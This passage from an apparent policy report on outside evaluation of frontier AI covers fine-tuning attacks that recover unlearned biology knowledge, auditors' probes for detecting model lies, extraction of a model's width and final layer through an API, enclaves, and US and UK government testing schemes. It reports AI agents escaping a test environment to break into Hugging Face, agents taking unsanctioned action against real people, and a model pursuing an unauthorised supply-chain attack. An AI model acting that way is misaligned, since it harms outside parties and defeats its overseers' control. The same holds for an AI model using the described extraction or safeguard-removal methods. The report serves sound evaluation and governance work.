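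Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested fine-tuning on a larger scale. They produced 65 models by applying eight unlearning methods to the open model Llama-3-8B, to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They attacked each model with five methods that change the input and six that change the model itself. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, fine-tuning also did at least as well as an attack that UK AISI had kept secret from most of the team.

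One of these models, a version of Llama, answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 26 per cent, close to guessing, afterwards. The best input attack raised the score only to 28 per cent, but fine-tuning raised it to 66 per cent. An evaluator who could change only the prompt would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had gone.

Although the training texts included biology papers, relearning biology from them is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the fine-tuning was so brief. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

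The study compares changing the input with changing the model, which is slightly different from comparing black-box with white-box access. Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so even some of the less successful attacks needed more than an ordinary API.

The 66 per cent is a realistic estimate of what an attacker could recover if the weights are public or stolen, or if customers can fine-tune the model. If nobody outside the company can retrain the model, it is a cautious upper estimate, and the 28 per cent may be nearer to the current risk. An evaluator should report both figures.

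*TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks of this kind, and defences against them, in a common toolkit that also measures whether a model remains useful afterwards. Without that measure, a tamper-resistant model may look better than it is. In the Che study, the one unlearning method that largely withstood fine-tuning also impaired the models' ability to write fluently.

### Access, data and compute together

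Most of these studies gave an auditor more access and tested whether the results improved. Goyal and colleagues also varied how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing capacity it had. They used a probe in place of a human auditor because no human team could repeat an audit under hundreds of conditions. They trained the probe to answer an audit question from the information available, then scored it on cases not used in training.

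Access began with the model's output alone, then expanded to include the scores or probabilities behind the output. It then extended to the hidden layers, the neural network's successive stages of processing, starting with the one closest to the output and working back towards the input. "Compute" meant the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries available | Parameters in the probe |
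|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect a falsified response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect a lie | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 |

**Fairness.** Each classifier made predictions about cases from two groups, and the auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

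A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so a regulator who compares a bank's decisions for two neighbourhoods needs enough decisions from each to get stable averages. With only two from each, the difference is mostly noise. Access to the model's hidden layers does not increase the sample size.

In the falsified-evidence task, the auditor sent a query, and a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a substitute query that produced the opposite decision with similar confidence. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

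With access to the output alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Adding the score behind the model's decision raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is still well short of reliable. With deeper access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

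Access mattered most here because the developer controlled the evidence. Either decision is plausible, so an auditor who sees only a yes or no has nothing to check. The hidden layers retain information about the input the model actually processed, which the auditor can compare with the query it sent. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers discard. Cen and Alur point out that black-box results reflect real behaviour, but this holds only if the developer passes on the real results.

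**Lies.** For the language models, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which a model either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model otherwise got the question right. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The layer closest to the output probably contains most of the information the probe can use to recognise this kind of lie, so the further layers mostly repeat it. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, even with plenty of data.

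The pattern varied between models. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma using only the text of the reply, so full access could add much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only one of the four models on which the probe kept improving with access to deeper layers. A rule that set the necessary access by testing Gemma would have given evaluators too little access to Mistral.

The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies, such as a model's false denial that it knew something. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, it fell to about 0.5 for two of the models, and deeper access made the results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model was following an instruction to lie, which would not help detect lies that arose in other ways.

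### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues plotted their results as contour lines, each connecting combinations of access and query count that gave equally accurate audits. The lines show how many more queries an auditor would need to make up for having less access, or whether no number of queries would be enough.

In lie detection, one hidden layer helped the auditor more than 2,900 additional transcripts did. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Mistral was again an exception, since more data could make up for the missing layers.

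An auditor estimating fairness can usually do without access to a model's hidden layers if it has enough queries and a good method of analysis. In the falsification task, however, no number of queries could replace deeper access when the auditor saw only the model's decisions. A regulator negotiating with a reluctant developer could therefore give up access to internals in a fairness audit in return for a higher query limit, but it should not make that trade if it suspects the developer of tampering with the results.

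AuditBench shows a similar trade between compute and internal access, although it wasn't designed to measure one. The agent found more when a second model generated large numbers of varied black-box prompts, which took extra compute, than it did with any white-box tool. Goyal and colleagues' finding that compute rarely helped in two of their tasks doesn't contradict this, because they counted only the size of the probe and not the effort spent choosing questions.

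The exchange rates are rough. The contour plots behind them show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs, probably most for those with the most erratic results. Other audit methods might do better with the same resources. The 3,000 transcripts are useful only if someone has labelled which ones contain lies, which a real auditor often cannot know.

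### From open models to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers could download. Che and colleagues used versions of one model with eight billion parameters. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both relied mainly on a single 70-billion-parameter model. The language models in the Goyal study had up to 72 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are the exception, but they concern Claude models from 2024.

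The fairness and falsification results are the furthest from frontier AI because the classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers. The explanation for the fairness result should still hold, because averages depend on sample size whatever produces the outputs. The falsification result is harder to transfer. An auditor might notice a swapped response from a language model just by reading it, because a paragraph reveals far more about the question it answers than a yes or no does. A dishonest developer would also be more likely to use a different, safer model to answer the auditor's questions, which the experiment did not test.

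The evidence for reading internals is also hard to generalise to other models and behaviours. The value of hidden layers differed among four open models of broadly similar size, and probes trained on one kind of lie often failed on another. An evaluator given a frontier model's activations would first need to show that a probe works on that model for the behaviour in question, using examples whose true answer is known, which only the developer might have.

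The case is stronger for two additions, output probabilities and fine-tuning, which both fall within AL2, the middle of the three access levels. Calculations from output probabilities are valid for any model that writes one token at a time, whatever its size, but they measure only the wording and the prompt that the evaluator chose. Fine-tuning has worked on at least one closed model as well as on open ones. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5. That model is several generations old, and the size of the effect may have changed, but an evaluator with permission to fine-tune a current model could measure it directly.

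## What can go wrong when outsiders get deep access, and how is it contained?

Evaluators with deeper access to a model can leak more of it. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist deeper access because they fear for their trade secrets and private data. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list the dangers in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed through workshops and consultations. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. The table gives some of their ratings.

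| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Internal test results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |

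These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. Even black-box access, where evaluators can only query the model, gets a high rating for getting past safeguards, so limiting evaluators to it does not remove the risk. The high rating for theft assumes that the evaluator can read the model's weights directly. Structured access, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for white-box work, makes theft much harder.

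### The main risks and the price of reducing them

The most serious loss would be the weights, because a thief would have the model without paying to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Structured access guards against such copying, but it limits evaluators to the tools the developer has built, and the developer has to pay to build and run them.

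Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without access to the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers limit the number of queries partly to prevent this, but the limits also make it harder for evaluators to find rare behaviour. Raising the limit for a named evaluator, under a contract that forbids training on the answers, is less risky for the developer than raising it for everyone.

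Trade secrets include a model's design, the make-up of its training data and the methods behind its safety training. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that even a model's size can matter, because it gives rivals a target. The usual protections are non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what the task requires. These protections may prevent researchers from publishing a result that depends on the secret.

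The danger that an evaluator will misuse a helpful-only model calls for different safeguards. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries. But a developer that reads the queries to catch misuse also learns the test questions. If those questions later end up in training data, the next model will score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

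Testing a model's safeguards can reveal ways around them. An evaluator may learn the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, or find a wording that gets past it, and anyone who steals the evaluator's notes learns the same things. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators view such details only in a monitored environment with time-limited access. Evaluators can also report a weakness to the developer privately and redact it from their published findings, though readers then have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

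An audit of how people use a model can expose customers' data, because the logs contain whatever customers typed. The developer can let auditors run approved searches that return only totals, or apply differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result to hide any one person's contribution. Both methods make it harder to see rare cases, which auditors looking for serious failures may need.

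Outside attackers can also get in through an evaluator's login. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to extract large volumes of data. An evaluator's account is a trusted outside connection, as Drift was, although Drift had nothing to do with evaluation. Hardware security keys and automatic expiry reduce this danger at little cost.

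Finally, an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Contracts can forbid disclosure, and an evaluator can assign separate teams to rival companies, but neither measure can make a person forget a useful idea. Few organisations have the skills to test frontier models, and limiting each to one developer would shrink that pool further and make it harder to compare models.

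### How outputs revealed a model's width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that an ordinary API can leak trade secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they worked out the hidden dimension of several commercial models. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, and it indicates the model's width and rough size.

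The inference rests on the model's last step. The model has computed a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, and must turn it into *l* scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed table of weights, **W**, with *l* rows and *h* columns:

scores = **W** × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, so the list of scores is long, but it is always a mixture of the same *h* columns. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the outputs lie on one plane because the model has only two columns to mix. An outsider who collects enough outputs can see that they all lie on a plane and conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

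The same reasoning applies to a full-size model. Put side by side in a table **Q**, the outputs from *n* prompts satisfy **Q** = **W** × **H**, where **H** holds the *n* hidden states. The rank of **Q**, which is its number of independent directions, cannot exceed *h*, and it almost always equals *h* once *n* is larger than *h* and the prompts vary. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of meaningful directions rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped rising.

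With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used the method on five of its models and got the right width for each. For under $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from outputs alone. The final layer is a small part of a model, with about 2 per cent of the weights (32,000 × 4,096) in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it and no immediate practical harm from its exposure. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since examined whether outputs also show that a narrower layer lies below the last.

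The commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them by combining two features, the display of output probabilities and an option to raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Each available defence made the APIs less useful to honest users. Without the option to adjust scores, they lose a way to steer a model's output, and adding noise makes the probabilities less accurate. A milder defence lets customers use either feature but not both in one query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

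The episode is a weak reason to withhold output probabilities from a vetted evaluator, because the evaluator works under a contract, its queries are logged, and the secret most clearly at risk is the model's width.

### Research APIs

A research API is a form of structured access built for evaluators, with more functions than the commercial API. After the developer approves a project, the evaluator submits a program specifying what to run and what to record, and gets back only the results.

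Bucknall and Trager proposed that such a service should offer output scores, fine-tuning, older versions of a model, related models of different sizes, and more information about each model. More trusted researchers would get more sensitive functions, and a board independent of the developer's research could decide who qualified. They left out functions for viewing or changing a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive for methods that were still immature. One interpretability researcher told them that interpretability work currently required "full code access to the model".

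A working system has since shown that researchers can study a model's internals remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes software that turns an experiment into a small file of instructions, which a shared service then inserts into a running model. In one example, a researcher sets three of the model's internal values, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". The service can host models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which is too big for most laboratories to run.

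But those models are open, so the service has no weights to protect. Bucknall and Trager warn that comprehensive access to activations is enough to approximate a model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to restrict which values users can take away. The developer would also have to secure another point of access to its systems.

A research API hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer can still see the evaluator's questions. The evaluator must trust the developer to run the promised model, return its real answers and keep the questions out of future training. That is a lot of trust to require in an audit meant to detect tampering, where even an auditor with access to hidden layers often failed to spot a swapped response.

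### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts the memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. This lets two parties use their secrets on the same machine without showing them to each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer but will not reveal their bank balances. They load an enclave with a short program that compares two numbers, check that it is running only that program, and enter their balances. The enclave outputs the richer person's name and erases everything else.

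An evaluation runs in much the same way:

1. One party rents a machine and starts an enclave with software that both accept.
2. The chip issues an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software, and each party compares it with the fingerprint it expects.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted channels. Each also submits the code it wants to run.
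4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes what it held.

The approval in step 4 is awkward because the code may itself contain secrets. One solution is to let each side black out parts of its code while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. If none of those functions can send data out, the other side can accept code it has not read.

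*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a first trial in 2024 by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. The trial protected no real secrets, since the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing time.

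In the 2026 trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, tested it with unpublished questions on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own unpublished questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator saw the model's weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

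In principle, the parties need only trust that the chip has no undiscovered flaw and that its manufacturer and the cloud company will not conspire against them. In practice, AVERI had to trust Google more than that, because Google had built the model, owned the cloud, and ran the service that signed and checked the attestation. Some of Gemini's code was also proprietary, and the team judged it too hard to replace for this project, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, AVERI and OpenMined, disclose these gaps. An evaluator that did not trust Google would want to use another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's.

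The 2026 trial was also small. It ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines. The 2024 team had already noted that the timing of messages between those machines might reveal something about the model's design. AVERI's test only involved sending questions and judging the answers, so it did not show that an enclave can safely support work on a closed model's activations or gradients.

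The processor's encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. Secrecy also means the developer can no longer monitor the evaluator's queries for misuse. With a helpful-only model, the developer would have to rely on vetting the evaluator and approving the code beforehand.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In an evaluation, the developer would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to a particular set of weights. It would then answer each of the evaluator's questions with the model's output and a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights.

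This would guard against swapped responses, because a developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed model never gave. The evaluator would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company, but it would still need some assurance that customers get the same model. The developer would also see the evaluator's questions in this arrangement.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still a research prospect for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy tools of this kind would probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. They do not describe an evaluation of a frontier model that used such a proof, and Hurel and colleagues include enclaves but not zero-knowledge proofs in their list of safeguards.

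### Supervised work on site

The oldest method is to have evaluators view confidential material on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list the measures other industries use: screening visitors, escorting them, giving them temporary accounts, keeping their own devices off the wireless network, and providing a room where they can read documents but not remove them. The developer's systems record which files each visitor opened.

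On-site access needs no new technology and works for a model of any size. It also suits material that no API can deliver, such as internal reports and conversations with staff. The evaluator cannot keep the weights or documents, but the developer can observe nearly everything the evaluator does. The evaluator must also trust that the developer has produced all the relevant records. Visitors will remember what they saw, so the developer has to rely on their discretion. Visits take a lot of staff time on both sides.

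Outsiders who work on site can still have limited access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than a black-box tester would have had. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

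### How well the safeguards answer developers' objections

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the risks of external access "can likely be mitigated" with technical tools and practices from other industries. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. To reduce the burden on a developer's staff, they recommend standard protocols and a dedicated liaison. Their argument relies mostly on analogy, because hardly anyone has tried deep access to a closed frontier model.

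Developers can reply that the analogy is imperfect, because a bank that loses a confidential file suffers a limited loss, while a copied set of weights may permanently give strangers a dangerous ability. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepts part of this objection. Its *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* warns that outside access can endanger both trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how deeper access affects theft and misuse as an unanswered question, and the ratings by Hurel and colleagues are still estimates.

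No independent evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a closed frontier model's weights or secrets. Hurel and colleagues illustrate each risk with a real incident, but say that their examples are not necessarily specific to evaluation. The closest example is the leak of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had itself distributed in a research release. In another case, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a contractor that helped to fine-tune Anthropic's models had left a folder of instructions open to anyone. In a third, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

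That record is mildly reassuring at best, because companies disclose few incidents and evaluators have rarely had access to anything as valuable as the weights. It does suggest that developers already accept comparable risks from their own employees and contractors, many of whom see more than an evaluator would.

The objections are therefore strongest for white-box work on the largest models. Nobody has yet shown that an enclave or a research API can protect a closed model of that size while an outsider studies its activations, so a developer can reasonably ask for trials on smaller models first. The objections are much weaker for access to output probabilities, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and supervised reading of internal reports. These kinds of access need only ordinary security measures and some staff time, and a developer that refuses them to a vetted evaluator should have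 to say which risk it cannot control.

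## What access do government evaluators have today?

Government evaluators have had some of the deepest access that developers allow outsiders, but only because the developers agreed to it. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI both rely on voluntary agreements. A newer American scheme, which President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026, is also voluntary and gives the national security agencies a larger role.

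### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two pre-release evaluations that the two institutes published jointly late that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

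On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of Grok. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the standards agency that houses CAISI:

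- CAISI can evaluate models before release and assess them again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.

The classified settings allow tests that CAISI could not otherwise run. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can produce secret information about nuclear weapons has to write questions that are themselves secret, and cannot send them to a company's ordinary servers.

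By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't break down this total, which seems to include assessments after release and other research, so CAISI may have examined far fewer models early enough to affect their release.

The announcement also omits much of what an outsider would need to judge the access. It gives no minimum number of days and doesn't mention fine-tuning, output probabilities or activations, so the access could be anything from black-box upwards. NIST also doesn't explain what happens when CAISI finds a serious danger, or who decides whether to tell the public. Developers may withdraw from the agreements, and CAISI has announced no way to prevent this.

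### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three parts of the government 60 days to design a review of powerful models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian ones. The review works as follows:

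1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government can help to select.

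Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. People often describe them as a review before public release, which can be much later. If a model were released as Mythos Preview was, the government would get access before the selected organisations.

*Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The order's 30-day maximum contains about 21 working days, which roughly matches the 20 business days that the EU Code sets as a minimum. A developer could therefore take part in the American scheme and offer only a week.

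The order also ties the label's threshold to cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The government would have to examine that model through CAISI's agreements instead.

Keeping the benchmark secret helps to stop its questions from leaking into training data, but outside researchers cannot check whether a high score predicts success in a real attack, or whether the agencies have set the threshold sensibly. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether to share them.

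The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a note to clients, concludes that the government has no veto and participating developers still decide when to release. If the NSA found during the 30 days that a model could break into well-defended networks, it could warn the developer and start repairing government systems, but it could not use the order to stop the release.

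### The August framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework for developers to take part in voluntary AI testing. It did not release the document or say what measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework.

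Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so it is looser than the order, which refers to a measured threshold for cyber capabilities. The classified benchmark may define these terms more precisely, but a developer without access to it would struggle to predict whether its next model will qualify.

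During the 30 days, the government would hold models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of who did. These rules respond to the order, which requires access to include protections against insider threats, cyberattacks and the loss of intellectual property.

It is less clear what the government would store. If officials received the weights, a thief who broke into the government's system could steal the whole model. If they received only a secure connection to the developer's servers, the storage rules would protect little more than test questions and results. WilmerHale expected weight handling, trade secrets and the length of the review to need "careful negotiation".

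Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions. This makes it more likely that the government tests the same model that customers later receive. The tests of GPT-5 were weaker in this respect because they used early checkpoints. Testing close to release also leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the government finds.

Open models are outside the framework. Once a developer has published a model's weights, government evaluators can download the model and test it without the developer's agreement. They cannot do this before publication, and publication cannot be reversed. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability the government reviews in a closed model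 could, within about half a year, be in a model anyone can download.

A lawsuit seeks disclosure of the framework. The order does not require publication and creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government in court, so a claim for disclosure has to rest on some other law.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing test questions would spoil the test, but the government could publish the length of the review, the storage rules and the conditions for taking part without doing so. Those details would also help outsiders judge whether the government looks after companies' models properly. Some security details could reasonably stay out of a public version.

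### Can a voluntary scheme bind in practice?

WilmerHale warned clients that the order's provisions "may well migrate" into procurement standards, cybersecurity guidance for particular industries, and contracts. A federal agency might buy only from developers that had submitted their models for review. A bank might then ask the same of its own suppliers because it expected its regulator to ask about it. A developer that refused would lose customers, even though no official had ordered it to take part.

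The government says it is cooperating with companies, not licensing them. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to New York Times reporting quoted by IAPP. The order supports that description, since it creates no penalty for companies that don't take part.

Events in September 2026 suggest that a White House request can nevertheless be enough. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model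 that comes out". The order does not mention such a policy.

Anthropic appeared to comply. It had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, and when it announced the model, it limited access to a set of American organisations while coordinating with the government on expanding access. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which goes well beyond a request.

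The episode doesn't prove that the companies had no choice. Anthropic, which declined to comment, may have had its own reasons to keep the model at home. But a developer that sells to the government, or may need its approval for something else, has an obvious reason to agree when the White House asks.

In October the administration changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a Telegraph report that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without damaging their relations with Washington. It also reported that Trump's new AI task force had told developers on October 9 that they must report security incidents involving their models. A company planning a release had to follow both changes through announcements and press reports, because the framework was not public.

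### Proposals for an outside check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the order's aims but criticises how it divides the work. The NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider can notice it.

The federation, a policy research group, proposes that the Department of Defense appoint independent assessors from among the country's federally funded research and development centres. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are laboratories that outside organisations run for the government. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose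 models they would assess.

Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The model for this is FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. The federation admits that another layer of assessment takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

The proposal would deal better with error than with conflicts of interest inside the government. The NSA belongs to the same department that would appoint the assessors, and the centres already work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. The centres could catch a badly designed test, but they might be slower to tell an important client that it had set the threshold too high or too low for reasons of its own. An extra assessment would also have to fit into a review of no more than 30 days, unless the assessors examined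 the benchmark in advance and left the assessment of individual models to the NSA.

The order gives no eligibility criteria for the trusted partners. The federation's other main proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

### UK AISI's access

UK AISI, set up in 2023, describes itself in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release.

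UK AISI has built up its access through a series of partnerships. In April 2024 it agreed to run joint tests with the American institute and share access to models. In September 2025 it described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and in December it expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it announced a deal with Microsoft covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, on the same day that CAISI announced its own deal with the company.

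In return for access, developers can get expert testing from UK AISI before a release without having to accept a regulator's orders. The British government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

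The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of its later work has gone beyond querying models. In July 2026 it described how its specialists had attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI systems. An outsider could not run these tests through a commercial API, because the monitors are part of the developer's internal controls and not part of the product.

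None of these partnerships stopped Anthropic from withholding a model from the institute in September. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit one. UK AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access, but the institute had no means of insisting on it. A British evaluator that depends on American companies also depends on the American government, regardless of its agreements with those companies.

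Access without safeguards has also caused problems during testing. The AI Security Institute ran some tests with safety filters disabled and an open internet connection to learn what a model could do for an attacker. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that, during one of these tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had, without permission, pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). In October it described changes to the security of its testing environment and the work that remained.

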